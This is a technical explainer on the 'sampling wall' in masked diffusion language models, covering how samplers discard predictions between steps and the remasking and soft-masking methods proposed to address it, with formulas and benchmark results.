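# The sampling wall in masked diffusion language models and the pathways built around it

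## How masked diffusion writes text and what each step discards

A masked diffusion language model writes text by starting with a row of blanks and filling them in over many passes. Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time from left to right, and each prediction depends only on the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model can fill several blanks in one pass, in any order, and can use the text on both sides of a blank. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MDLM, the version of this approach that much later work builds on.

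After each pass, MDLM keeps only the tokens it has written. For every blank, the network has also computed a long vector of numbers and, from it, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. MDLM discards both, and the next pass starts over from the partly filled text. Several research groups have proposed ways to keep some of this information, but they disagree about what is worth keeping. Losing it may also do less harm than the amount discarded suggests.

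### From tokens to probabilities

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. The widely used GPT-2 vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Masked diffusion adds one more symbol, the mask, which stands for a blank. Because a network computes with numbers, it first looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a vector learned in training. In the small models used in many experiments on this question, an embedding has 768 numbers. The mask has the same embedding at every blank.

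The embeddings then go through a stack of Transformer layers, which mix information between positions. The stack outputs another vector of 768 numbers at each position, called the final hidden state. This vector depends on the whole partly filled text, so two blanks that went in with the same embedding come out with different hidden states. A last layer turns each final hidden state into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

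A denoising step is one such pass over the sequence, followed by the choice of which blanks to fill. A token that the sampler writes into a blank is called a committed token, and it becomes part of the input to later steps. A blank left unfilled is called a retained mask.

### Masking and its reversal

"Diffusion" refers to the training method, in which the network learns to undo a controlled amount of damage to real text. A time variable t measures the damage, from 0 (intact text) to 1 (all masks). At time t, each token remains intact with probability α(t), independently of the other tokens, and otherwise a mask has replaced it. Once masked, a token stays masked for all later t. The function α is called the schedule, and it is usually linear, α(t) = 1 − t, so about half the tokens are masks at t = 0.5.

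Generation runs the clock backwards, from t = 1 towards 0, in steps from t to some smaller s. Committed tokens stay as they are. For a position that is still a mask at time t, Bayes' rule gives two outcomes:

- it remains a mask with probability (1 − α(s)) / (1 − α(t));
- it becomes token v with probability (α(s) − α(t)) / (1 − α(t)) × p(v), where p(v) is the network's probability for v at that position.

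Under the linear schedule, the two fractions simplify to s/t and (t − s)/t. In a step from t = 0.5 to s = 0.4, the share of masked positions is meant to fall from 50% to 40%, so the sampler fills each mask with probability (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2. If the network gives "cup" a probability of 0.6 at one mask, "mug" 0.3 and all other tokens 0.1 combined, the sampler writes "cup" with probability 0.12, "mug" with 0.06 and some other token with 0.02, and it leaves the mask in place with probability 0.8.

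A text of 1,024 positions has about 512 masks at the start of this step. The network produces a full distribution for each mask, or some 26 million probabilities. The sampler commits about 102 tokens and leaves about 410 masks, so it discards roughly 80% of the distributions entirely. This share falls over the course of a run. With ten equal steps, the sampler fills a tenth of the masks in the first step, half of the remaining masks in the ninth, and all that are left in the last. On average, the network predicts each position five and a half times, and the sampler uses one of those predictions.

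In the basic scheme, the schedule alone determines whether a position gets a token at a given step, and the network's probabilities only determine which token it gets. Many working systems choose positions differently. Dream-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, commits a fixed number of tokens per step at the positions where its predictions are most certain. This is a better way to choose positions, but it discards just as many predictions. A ten-step run still has to commit tokens at about 102 of 512 masked positions at the midpoint and discard the predictions for the rest. Some samplers also turn committed tokens back into masks. The basic sampler draws each position separately, so when it commits two tokens in the same step, neither is conditioned on the other.

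The training loss is simple. Draw a random t, mask the text accordingly, run the network once, and compute

loss = (1/t) × Σ −log p(correct token),

where the sum runs over the masked positions. Committed positions add nothing, because the model copies them. The factor 1/t is what the linear schedule makes of a general weight, −α′(t)/(1 − α(t)), where α′ is the slope of the schedule. It has an easy reading: a text at time t has about t × L masks, if L is its length, so dividing by t stops the heavily masked examples from dominating merely because they have more blanks. Shi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Simplified and Generalized Masked Diffusion for Discrete Data*, and Sahoo and colleagues both arrived at this form, a weighted average of ordinary fill-in-the-blank losses. Averaged over t, it is an upper bound on the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the text.

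Each training example is one masked text at a single moment, with no previous steps. Training therefore takes little compute, but the network never learns to use anything from an earlier step.

### The sampling wall

Jo, Yoon and colleagues named this loss the sampling wall in *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (October 2025). They define it as a form of information collapse in which sampling reduces a distribution over plausible tokens and their relative likelihoods to a vector with a 1 in the slot of the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. In their example with a two-token vocabulary, the network predicts [0.49, 0.51] at one position, which is almost evenly split, and [0.20, 0.80] at another, which is fairly confident. If the sampler draws the second token at both positions, the next step receives [0, 1] for each, with no information about which choice was nearly arbitrary and which was confident.

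When the sampler commits a token, as in the example, the next step at least receives the chosen word. When it keeps a mask, the next step receives the same mask embedding whether the network gave "cup" a probability of 0.6 or spread its prediction evenly over thousands of words. Hersche, Moor-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models*, emphasize this second loss: the sampler must either replace each mask or keep it, and keeping it discards the prediction. For most of a run, the sampler keeps far more masks than it replaces. The discarded information would arguably also be more useful at a masked position, because that position is still open. In the basic scheme a committed token is final, so knowing that it was a doubtful choice could only influence the positions around it.

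Sampling limits how much information can pass from one step to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 50,257 carries at most log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits, while a final hidden state of 768 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold up to 12,288 bits, nearly 800 times as much. The full list of probabilities has about 65 times as many numbers as the hidden state, which is why Jo and colleagues chose to pass on the hidden state instead.

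The 12,288 bits are an upper limit on what a carried state could hold. Many different settings of the 768 numbers lead to practically the same predictions, and a network may use only a small part of the space. It may also fill the space with information that the next step could recompute from the partly filled text, since the network computed the vector from that text. Only experiments can show how far below the limit a trained model stays.

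Jo and colleagues hypothesize that the wall does harm, suggesting that it "may underlie" two inefficiencies others had already reported in diffusion models: steps that change nothing and predictions that swing back and forth.

### Idle steps

An idle step is one in which the sampler commits no token. In *Beyond Masked and Unmasked*, Chao, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated MDLM's sampling process and found that 37% of 1,024 steps left the sequence unchanged. They also derived this figure mathematically.

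Let there be L positions and T equal steps under the linear schedule. A position is still a mask at time t with probability t, and the step from t to s = t − 1/T then commits it with probability (t − s)/t. The product is t − s = 1/T, whatever t is. Each position therefore has the same chance, 1/T, of receiving its token at any given step, as if it had picked its step by lot. The probability that none of the L positions picked a particular step is (1 − 1/T)^L, and over all T steps the expected number of idle ones is

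T × (1 − 1/T)^L ≈ T × e^(−L/T).

With L = T = 1,024 this comes to about 376 steps, or 37%, a share close to 1/e. Jo and colleagues counted idle steps in 512 generated texts at three settings, and their averages match the formula:

| Steps for 1,024 positions | Idle steps, by the formula | Idle steps, measured average | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 2% |
| 512 | 69 | 69 | 14% |
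| 1,024 | 376 | 376 | 37% |

A measurement that Hersche and colleagues made for another purpose is also consistent with the formula. They timed ordinary masking over 1,024 steps with a sampler that skips the network whenever nothing has changed since the last step. Their profile shows 636 network calls, and the formula predicts about 648. The number of calls varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 10, so a gap of about 12 is unremarkable.

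With that sampler, a step that leaves the text unchanged does not require running the network again, provided the network does not take t as an input. The same text then gives the same probabilities, so the sampler can store its last prediction and draw from it again, as Sahoo and colleagues pointed out in 2024. The 37% is therefore a share of nominal steps, and a sensible implementation does almost no computation for the steps that leave the text unchanged.

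The number of idle steps depends only on L, T and the schedule, so even a perfect predictor would have just as many. In *Why Masking Diffusion Works*, Amin, Gruver and Wilson (2025) argue that masking diffusion outperforms other kinds of discrete diffusion because it builds in the known distribution of the times at which positions change, leaving the network to learn only what they change to. A sampler that commits a fixed number of tokens per step, as Dream-7B does, has no idle steps. The wall lets only tokens pass between steps, so a step that commits none contributes nothing. If something else passed too, the input would change even when the text did not, and the step could keep refining the prediction. Chao and colleagues instead split each token into parts that the sampler can reveal separately, so that fewer steps go by without any change.

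### Oscillating predictions

The other symptom is oscillation in the predictions at positions still open, since a masked model's committed tokens do not change. The model may favour one word for a blank, then another, then the first again. Jo and colleagues attribute this to every step predicting the same finished text from scratch, using only the current tokens. One unlucky draw can then throw off the predictions that follow. In their sketch, the sampler picks a low-probability word, "loud", and the neighbouring predictions swing.

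Jo and colleagues use two quantities to track this. Temporal KL divergence compares the network's distribution at each position with its distribution 20 steps earlier and averages the difference over positions, so a high value means that predictions are changing quickly. Token-prediction entropy is the average uncertainty of the distributions at a given step. Neither measure isolates oscillation. A prediction that moves steadily towards the right word raises temporal KL divergence as much as one that moves back and forth, and Jo and colleagues interpret a high value early in the run as progress and a low value late in the run as stability. High entropy may simply mean that several continuations would fit the text so far well.

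Even a good model should change its predictions elsewhere when the sampler commits new tokens, because those tokens are new evidence. Attributing the oscillation to the wall would require knowing how much of the change in predictions exceeds what the new tokens justify, and the two measures do not separate the excess from the justified change. The connection between the wall and oscillation is therefore plausible, but much less firmly established than the count of idle steps.

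### Two-pass training

The network has to be trained to use more than tokens at each step. Ordinary training is fast because it doesn't run any previous steps, but this also means it has no carried state to train on. For example, masking half of a real text directly produces a training example at t = 0.5. To include the carried state exactly as it arises in generation, training would have to run the model from the all-mask start up to the step in question for every example and adjust the weights through the whole chain, which would be far too slow.

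Jo and colleagues and Hersche and colleagues take the same shortcut, which goes back to a method named self-conditioning that Ting Chen, Ruixiang Zhang and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022. The network runs twice on the same masked text:

1. In the first pass the carried state is empty. The output serves as a stand-in for whatever the previous step would have left behind.
2. In the second pass the network receives the masked text together with the stand-in. Training computes the loss on this prediction alone.

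There is usually a stop-gradient between the passes, so the second pass uses the first pass's output as a fixed input and training does not adjust the computation that produced it. Both methods also skip the first pass for some examples, 10% in the main loopholing models and 20% in the small soft-masking models, because the network must also handle the first step of generation, when there is nothing to carry over.

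The stand-in differs from the state carried during generation in two ways. It is computed from the same masked text that the second pass receives, while the carried state comes from an earlier text with at least as many blanks. It also reflects only one pass, while a vector carried through a 1,024-step run may have accumulated changes from hundreds of steps. Testing whether a network trained on the stand-in handles the accumulated state well requires generating text with it.

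Two passes also take more compute than one, which complicates comparison with an ordinary model. Hersche and colleagues therefore report two settings. "Iso-update" gives both models the same number of weight updates, so the two-pass model does about twice as many forward passes. "Iso-compute" gives both the same number of forward passes, so the two-pass model gets half as many updates.

### How researchers score the results

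Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text it did not train on. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a value of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens. An autoregressive model gives the exact perplexity, but the training loss for masked diffusion gives only an upper bound. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, Sahoo and colleagues report an upper bound of 23.21 for MDLM and an exact perplexity of 17.54 for an autoregressive model. Some of that gap may exist because MDLM's true perplexity is lower than the bound.

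The likelihood bound has another weakness for models with a carried state. The evaluation uses the same two-pass stand-in as training and scores single predictions on randomly masked text, so it never follows a state through a whole run. Jo and colleagues concede that likelihood alone can hardly show whether a method gets past the sampling wall, so they turn to tests on generated text.

The most common of these is generative perplexity, which measures how improbable the diffusion model's text is under a separate model, usually GPT-2 Large. Lower is better, and real OpenWebText passages score a little under 15. The absolute values depend heavily on the set-up. For MDLM with 1,024 steps, Jo and colleagues report 108.94 and Hersche and colleagues report 50.46. Hersche and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which keeps odd words out of the text by drawing only from the most likely tokens, here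 those that together make up 90% of the probability. Only the differences within each paper are therefore informative.

Repetitive text can also get a good generative perplexity score, because it is very predictable. Researchers therefore report sentence entropy alongside it. For each sample, they count how often each token occurs, turn the counts into shares q, and compute −Σ q log q. One token repeated throughout gives 0, and 1,024 different tokens would give 6.93. Real OpenWebText samples average about 5.44. A sharp drop below that suggests that a model's low perplexity comes from repetition. Entropy ignores token order, so scrambling a readable text doesn't change its score. Self-BLEU measures similarity between samples by counting the short phrases they share, and lower values mean more variety. Jo and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4.1 grade samples from 1 to 10 for consistency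 and naturalness.

MAUVE compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones. It turns each text into a vector with a language model (again GPT-2 Large) and scores from 0 to 1 how closely the two distributions match. Samples can look much worse on MAUVE than on generative perplexity. The same MDLM samples with a generative perplexity of 50.46 score only 0.034 on MAUVE in tests by Hersche and colleagues, where an autoregressive model scores 0.760.

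All these scores depend on how many steps the sampler may take. The step budget is the number of denoising steps divided by the maximum number of tokens to generate. At a budget of 1/1, a text of 1,024 tokens gets 1,024 steps. At 1/4, it gets 256, and generation takes roughly a quarter of the computation. The sampler then commits four tokens per step on average, drawing each one independently of the others. This makes tokens that do not fit together more likely, while idle steps almost disappear.

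## The case for passing only tokens between steps

The share of predictions that a sampler discards does not show how much a later step could have gained from them. A perfect predictor, which gives the exact probability of every token at every blank given the visible text, would gain nothing from the discarded predictions, however large their share.

### Why a perfect predictor needs no memory

Take a clean text x, a partly masked version z_s and a more heavily masked version z_t. The noising process makes z_t by hiding further tokens of z_s at random, without looking at x again. This makes it a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before. In symbols, q(z_t | z_s, x) = q(z_t | z_s), and Bayes' rule gives

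q(x | z_s, z_t) = q(x | z_s) × q(z_t | z_s, x) / q(z_t | z_s) = q(x | z_s).

Generation runs the other way, so z_t is the text the network received at the previous step and z_s is the text it receives now. Suppose the previous text was "The ? drank its ?" and the current one is "The cat drank its ?". The current text keeps every word of the previous one, and the old prediction for the last blank was made without "cat".

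The same holds for anything the network computed from the previous text, including its probabilities and final hidden states. These are all functions of z_t, so they give no further information about x once z_s is known.

This also applies to the near-even choice in Jo and colleagues' example. If the true odds are 49 to 51 and the sampler draws the second token, the remaining blanks have to fit that token, whatever the odds were.

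Idle steps, which commit no tokens, also lose their importance because they leave the ideal prediction unchanged, with nothing to refine. For any clean text that agrees with the visible tokens, the probability of a particular pattern of m masks among L positions is (1 − α)^m × α^(L−m). This factor is the same for all such texts, so it cancels in Bayes' rule, and the ideal prediction depends only on the visible tokens, not on the time t. *Discrete Flow Matching* (2024) proves this, and *What Does a Discrete Diffusion Model Learn?* (2026) reaches the same result.

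Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) come close to stating the Markov argument in *Non-Markovian Discrete Diffusion with Causal Language Models*. They call the information in successive states of ordinary masking "highly limited and redundant", and they change the noising process to make earlier states useful. Their model, CaDDi, learns from states that are each made by corrupting the clean text independently, so one state may show a word that another hides. They prove that the history reduces uncertainty whenever the process is not Markovian. CaDDi reads a window of recent states, and they recommend a window of four. Those states are token sequences, so CaDDi still passes only tokens between steps.

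### What a real network loses

An ordinary sampler therefore throws away computation, not information. In Sudoku, for example, the clues of a proper puzzle determine every missing digit, so no earlier state could add information. Yet when Zhou, Wu and Zanette (2026), in *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference*, trained an eight-layer masked diffusion model on hard puzzles, ordinary sampling solved only 48.7% of the test set.

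Each pass runs through the same number of layers, but a carried state might let the next pass continue where the last one stopped. The Markov argument cannot rule this out, because it concerns what the text determines, not how much computation is needed to extract that information. *The data geometry of masking diffusion* (2026) treats the two separately, first analysing samplers with an exact predictor and then adding an error term for a learned one.

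Drawing tokens independently within a step causes a further problem, even for a perfect predictor. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that could begin "They sell" or "She sells" but comes out as "She sell". Carrying a state between steps would not prevent this, since the clash arises within a single step. Erasing one of the two words and predicting it again could fix the mismatch.

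### Remasking with ReMDM

Remasking means turning committed tokens back into masks so that the network can predict them again. ReMDM, the sampler that Wang and colleagues introduced, adds one quantity to the ordinary procedure, the probability σ of erasing a committed token. A step from time t to time s goes as follows:

1. The network predicts a distribution for every mask.
2. The sampler turns each committed token back into a mask with probability σ.
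3. It fills each position that was already a mask with probability (α(s) − (1 − σ)α(t)) / (1 − α(t)), drawing the token from the network's distribution.

The third formula raises the filling rate just enough to make up for the erasures. In a step from t = 0.5 to s = 0.4 with σ = 0.02, a text of 1,024 positions loses about 10 of its 512 committed tokens. The sampler fills each mask with probability 0.22 instead of 0.20, which adds about 113 tokens. The net gain is about 102, the same as in ordinary sampling. The largest σ that keeps the formula valid is (1 − α(s))/α(t), which is 0.8 here. At that value, the sampler would fill every mask and erase four fifths of the tokens already committed.

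Because the expected share of masks at each time stays the same, the training loss changes only in its weights. Wang and colleagues could therefore apply the sampler to existing MDLM networks without retraining them. For long runs, they also added a loop. The sampler first writes 90% of the text without erasing anything. It then loops for half of the run, erasing and rewriting tokens while keeping that share constant, and finally fills the remaining blanks. With 1,024 steps and σ = 0.02, it rewrites each position about nine times on average during the loop.

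Hersche and colleagues ran the same comparison as a baseline for their own method. At the full step budget, they found that ReMDM raised MAUVE from 0.034 to 0.411 and lowered generative perplexity from 50.46 to 28.62. (They also combined remasking with soft-masking, which improved the scores further.) Wang and colleagues' own figures are similar, and cover a wider range of budgets:

| Steps for 1,024 tokens | MAUVE, ordinary sampling | MAUVE, ReMDM | Generative perplexity, ReMDM | Sentence entropy, ReMDM |
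|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.015 | 0.057 | 42.5 | 5.43 |
| 256 | 0.023 | 0.216 | 30.5 | 5.34 |
| 512 | 0.031 | 0.350 | 21.1 | 5.21 |
| 1,024 | 0.042 | 0.403 | 28.6 | 5.38 |
| 2,048 | 0.037 | 0.610 | 22.8 | 5.30 |
| 4,096 | 0.035 | 0.656 | 17.6 | 5.20 |

Ordinary sampling gains almost nothing from steps beyond 1,024, while ReMDM approaches the autoregressive model's score of 0.760. Perplexity jumps between 512 and 1,024 steps, but the settings also change there, since the shorter runs use σ = 0.04 throughout and no loop. Entropy rises at the same point, so part of the low perplexity at 512 steps probably comes from less varied text. Wang and colleagues warn that tuning the erasure schedule can lower generative perplexity to 1.5 with text that only repeats the word "love".

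So a large part of the baseline's poor performance comes from the model being unable to change tokens once it has chosen them, and a sampler can fix this without a new pathway. The gains look much smaller on a stronger model. On LLaDA-8B, an open masked diffusion model with eight billion parameters, ReMDM raised accuracy on the arithmetic game Countdown from 45.2% to 46.1%.

Remasking also breaks the Markov argument. In the noising process that corresponds to ReMDM, a noisier state can hold a token that the less noisy state has masked. In the example above, this happens at 2.5% of the positions masked at s. The previous text then contains a token that the current text lacks, and ReMDM discards it. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025) permits the same kind of erasure by making all noisy states independent given the clean text. Keeping a few past texts, as CaDDi does, would preserve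 the erased tokens without a hidden vector.

### Using erasure to buy computation

Zhou and colleagues treat remasking as a way of thinking for longer. In their method, Random Remask-Denoise, the network first guesses the complete text. The sampler then keeps the tokens at a random subset of positions, masks the rest, and has the network complete the text again, so only tokens pass from one guess to the next. The sampler repeats this at the same masking level until the guess stops changing or it reaches a limit, then moves to a lower level.

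They also derive a bound that does not assume a perfect network. Let D be the gap between the distribution of real texts and that of the current guesses, measured as KL divergence. After one more round,

new D ≤ ρ × old D + ε.

The factor ρ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the sampler masks more, because heavy masking erases earlier mistakes. The term ε is the network's prediction error, which typically grows with heavier masking because the network has less text to work from. Masking heavily at first and lightly later is a sensible compromise between the two.

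On the hard Sudoku puzzles, this raised accuracy from 48.7% to 93.5% with the same trained network, while ReMDM reached 54.7% with the same maximum budget. Additional training on the network's own partial solutions raised accuracy to 97.5%. A network too shallow to solve most of these puzzles with ordinary sampling can evidently solve them by writing digits, erasing some and trying again. At the largest budget, the version with additional training took 49.4 seconds per puzzle, about 77 times as long as ordinary sampling. Sudoku also suits the method unusually well, because each rule involves only nine cells and a few correct digits greatly narrow the possibilities for the rest.

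### Which tokens to erase

Many remasking methods for larger models erase the tokens the network is least confident in. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them, WINO, Saber and COVER, on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B using four mathematics and programming benchmarks. Earlier evaluations had mostly compared such methods with samplers that commit a fixed number of tokens per step. The paper used a stronger baseline, Fast-dLLM, which commits every token whose probability passes a threshold and never erases any.

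LLaDA and Dream both write their answers in blocks from left to right. With the usual blocks of 32 tokens, WINO, the best of the three, raised the top accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points on LLaDA and 0.5 on Dream, and each step took longer. With blocks of 128 tokens, it gained 1.3 and 1.5 points, but still did worse than Fast-dLLM with blocks of 32.

To see why, Frković and colleagues looked at what happened after each erasure. WINO checks a committed token by estimating how probable it would be if its position were blank. An exact version of this check takes far more compute and gave no better accuracy, so the estimate was not the problem. In roughly 75% to 95% of cases, the network filled the blank with the same token again. Erasing the neighbouring tokens as well did not help. They conclude that the network is the bottleneck and that effective remasking may need changes in training.

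This result is unsurprising given the Markov argument. A plain mask holds no trace of the rejected word, so if the surrounding text has hardly changed, the prediction should hardly change either. It is unclear whether carrying state between steps would help, because that state could preserve the information that favored the rejected word as easily as the information that led to its rejection.

Remasking helps more when the sampler is fast or chooses positions at random. WINO added about 3.2 points on average to dUltra, a learned sampler that fills positions randomly and needs few passes. *ReMaRL* (Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose what to erase. At each step, a schedule fixes how many positions may hold tokens. The network scores all positions, the highest-scoring ones keep or receive a token, and the rest are masked. It is trained by reinforcement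 learning, with rewards only for correct final answers, while LLaDA-8B itself stays unchanged.

With eight passes for a 256-token answer, this policy solved 50.04% of the school mathematics problems in the benchmark GSM8K, compared with 38.26% for a version trained without remasking. At 32 tokens per pass, clashes between independent draws should be common, which probably explains why remasking helps so much more here than in the slower runs of Frković and colleagues. The policy also reads LLaDA's final hidden states, and without them accuracy fell to 45.08%, so they contain useful information about which tokens to trust. The policy uses that information within the step and still passes only tokens to the next one.

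*Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) modifies LLaDA2.1-mini, a 16-billion-parameter model that can already replace a committed token directly with another. It turns the token back into a mask instead, because it argues that a wrong word in the context does more damage than a blank. In the sentence "I went to ? and visited the ? Tower", the model gave "Eiffel" a probability of 0.97 when the first blank was filled with "France" and 0.82 when it was masked. When the first blank was filled with "Japan", the model gave "Tokyo" a probability of 0.91.

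Yao tried three signals for identifying a suspect token: a low current probability, a confident prediction of some other token, and a sharp fall in probability since the last step. The main tests used the first signal and allowed one erasure per position and at most a quarter of the eligible tokens per step. On CMATH, a set of Chinese elementary mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 82.33% to 88.25%. In 155 of the original 194 errors, the reasoning reached the right answer but the final output garbled it, for instance by turning 18 into 188. Erasure repaired 92 of these errors (59.4%) and introduced 30 new ones. Most of the other eleven benchmarks changed by less than a point, and the programming test HumanEval+ fell from 64% to 61%.

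Yao argues that targeted erasure beats random erasure as long as the detector does better than chance, because random erasure destroys correct words along with wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite on Sudoku. With random erasure, a sixteenfold increase in the budget raised accuracy from 65.8% to 97.5%, but when they erased the least confident tokens instead, the same increase raised it only from 68.7% to 69.6%. Yao's calculation covers the context after a single round. Over hundreds of rounds, a correct digit erased by chance can return, while a confident wrong digit may never be erased under a confidence rule. For a garbled last digit in otherwise sound text, one targeted correction takes much less computation than repeated random erasure.

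### Hidden work inside a single step

Even when only tokens pass between steps, much of the computation doesn't appear in them. In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, He, Welleck and Fried (2026) studied the positions that remain masked, which they call latent tokens. Inside the network, a position about to receive a token can draw on the vectors at all the other masked positions. In a Sudoku, the tentative work on one empty cell can therefore inform the digit placed in another.

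He and colleagues trained a variant whose blanks could use the committed tokens but not each other. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to match people with attributes. The variant processed only about half as many tokens. They also varied the number of latent tokens in an existing language model that allows this without retraining. Generative perplexity fell from about 48 to 40 as the number grew, compared with 36.48 for an ordinary masked model.

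Extra positions seem to help because the model learns to guess what belongs in each one, not simply because the network has more room to compute. He et al. tested this by adding blank future positions to left-to-right models on a large Sudoku task. Adding more positions improved quality when training required a prediction at each of them, but made the results worse when training scored only the next token.

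These experiments give the best reason so far to think the sampler discards something useful, since the vectors at positions that stay masked contribute to the tokens it keeps. They don't show that the next step needs the old vectors, because they changed what masked positions could share within one pass, and an ordinary model recomputes its vectors at every step from the updated text.

### A complete written record

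A token-only model does not carry hidden activations from one pass to the next, so each step can influence later ones only through the text. A researcher who saves the sequence after every step therefore has the full input to every later pass, except the time t in networks that use it. They can change a word, rerun the remaining steps and see what difference it makes. With remasking, the record also includes the words that the sampler later erased. Some systems store internal vectors for finished blocks to save time, but if these are exactly the vectors that the tokens would produce again, the text still determines what comes next.

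The firm advantage of passing only tokens between steps is that no chain of unread computation runs for longer than one pass, provided a person can make sense of the text in between. The tokens are a complete record of what passes between steps, but they may not explain much. Early in a run, the record may be a few scattered words among a thousand masks, and those words may give no clue to why the network preferred them. The choice of which positions to fill can also reflect hidden computation.

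## Soft-masking: passing the likeliest candidate tokens

Hersche and colleagues introduced soft-masking in October 2025. At each position the sampler leaves masked, the next step receives the mask mixed with the few tokens that had the highest predicted probabilities. Committed tokens pass on unchanged, as they do in a token-only model. The method adds only three trainable parameters to the network.

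### The blend

For a retained mask, soft-masking replaces the mask embedding m with

(1 − λ) × m + λ × Σ πᵢ × eᵢ,

where eᵢ is the embedding of candidate i. The sum runs over the k tokens with the highest probabilities at that position. The numbers πᵢ are those probabilities, scaled up so that they add to 1, and the weight λ determines how much of the mask gives way to the candidates.

Suppose the network predicts "cup" with a probability of 0.6, "mug" with 0.3 and "glass" with 0.1. With k = 3 and λ = 0.5, the next step receives 0.5 of the mask, 0.3 of "cup", 0.15 of "mug" and 0.05 of "glass". With k = 1, it receives 0.5 of the mask and 0.5 of "cup".

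The scaling hides something. Probabilities of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, with the other 0.8 spread thinly over the vocabulary, lead to the same three shares. Only λ distinguishes this vague prediction from the firm one, and it does so through the entropy H of the full distribution:

λ = ω_s × σ(ω_a × (−H − ω_b)).

The sigmoid function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. ω_s is the highest weight a blank can get, ω_b sets the entropy at which a blank gets half that weight, and ω_a sets how sharply the weight falls as entropy grows. All positions and steps share these three parameters.

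Training starts with ω_a at about 6.67, ω_b at −0.75 and ω_s close to zero, so the model begins almost as an ordinary masked model. Candidates gain influence only if training raises ω_s. At the starting values of ω_a and ω_b, a blank whose prediction is fully certain (zero entropy) gets 99% of the maximum weight. The "cup" blank, with an entropy of 0.90, gets 27%, and a blank with an entropy of 1.5 gets less than 1%.

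Hersche and colleagues use k = 3 for general text and mathematics and k = 1 for code, because larger values gave little or no benefit.

### Training and generation

The training algorithm is a version of two-pass training. Each update goes as follows:

1. Draw a text and a time t, and mask the text as usual. For the larger models t lies between 0.2 and 0.8, because extreme values make training unstable.
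2. Run a copy of the network, whose weights training will not adjust, to get a distribution for every blank.
3. Turn these distributions into blends, put them in place of the masks, and run the network again.
4. Compute the usual loss from the second prediction, and adjust the network and the three blend parameters together, with a much higher learning rate for the three parameters.

The three parameters can still learn, because the blend comes after the stop-gradient in the second step. In the larger models, half of the updates skip the blend and use plain masks.

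Generation starts from plain masks. After each pass, the sampler chooses tokens and positions as usual, and soft-masking fills the remaining blanks with blends for the next pass. In a test with 1,024 steps, soft-masking increased the time per text from 19.78 to 22.26 seconds, mostly because of the search for the top candidates.

The carried state consists of up to k tokens and their weights, at retained masks only. The blend is a vector of 768 numbers in the small model, but anyone with the embedding table can rebuild it from the tokens and weights. For k = 3, the token names take about 47 bits and three 16-bit numbers take another 48. The total is about 95 bits per mask, compared with up to 12,288 for a final hidden state. Each step computes new blends from the latest prediction, so an older candidate still has an effect only if it influenced that prediction.

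The sampler also does not always write the leading candidate. In an eight-token example from Hersche and colleagues, "search" was the leading candidate at one position, with high confidence, but the sampler then wrote "word" there.

### Between masked and uniform diffusion

Hersche and colleagues describe soft-masking as between masked diffusion and uniform diffusion. Uniform diffusion adds noise by replacing words with random other words instead of masks, so the network always reads a full sequence of words, some of them wrong. Any word can change at any step.

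With λ = 0, soft-masking is ordinary masked diffusion. With λ = 1 and k = 1, the input at each open position is the network's top prediction from the previous step. The network then receives a complete draft, as in uniform diffusion, and can revise its predictions at open positions. But the sampler still tracks which positions are open and keeps committed tokens fixed. The wrong tokens in the draft also come from the network's own predictions, whereas uniform diffusion draws them at random from the vocabulary.

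Intermediate weights keep part of the mask in the input, which is useful partly because the mask marks a position as open. A network that receives the time t can also use t to estimate how much of the text is still provisional, but a network without t has to rely on the masks. The learned weights fit this idea. Training raised ω_s from near zero to almost 1 in a small model that receives t, while ω_s stayed much lower in Dream-7B, which does not receive t. The comparison is loose because the Dream models also had a much shorter training run that adjusted only small added modules.

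### Results in a small model

The main small-scale tests use MDLM with 169 million parameters, trained on OpenWebText. Hersche and colleagues started with a finished MDLM network with a validation perplexity of 23.14 and trained it for another 100,000 updates. Perplexity fell to 21.63 with soft-masking and 22.88 with ordinary masking, so extra training alone accounts for 0.26 of the 1.51 improvement. The soft-masking run took 139 hours on four GPUs, compared with 64 for the ordinary run. The soft-masking score also comes from a second pass over each masked text, which the ordinary model doesn't get.

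Models trained from scratch show a larger effect. With as many updates as ordinary MDLM, soft-masking reached a perplexity of 21.47, compared with 23.21 for MDLM. With half as many updates, and so about the same compute, it reached 22.36. The next table gives MAUVE for texts of 1,024 tokens, using the equal-compute model:

| Steps | Ordinary masking | Soft-masking | ReMDM | ReMDM with soft-masking |
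|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.017 | 0.143 | 0.075 | 0.316 |
| 256 | 0.025 | 0.417 | 0.199 | 0.667 |
| 512 | 0.036 | 0.498 | 0.292 | 0.559 |
| 1,024 | 0.034 | 0.596 | 0.411 | 0.766 |

Soft-masking alone beats ReMDM at every step budget, even though it never erases a committed token. Ordinary MDLM's low scores therefore don't come only from its inability to change tokens. Combining the two methods raises the score further, and at 1,024 steps it slightly exceeds the autoregressive model's 0.760. Soft-masking also lowers generative perplexity, from 50.46 to 24.63 at 1,024 steps without remasking.

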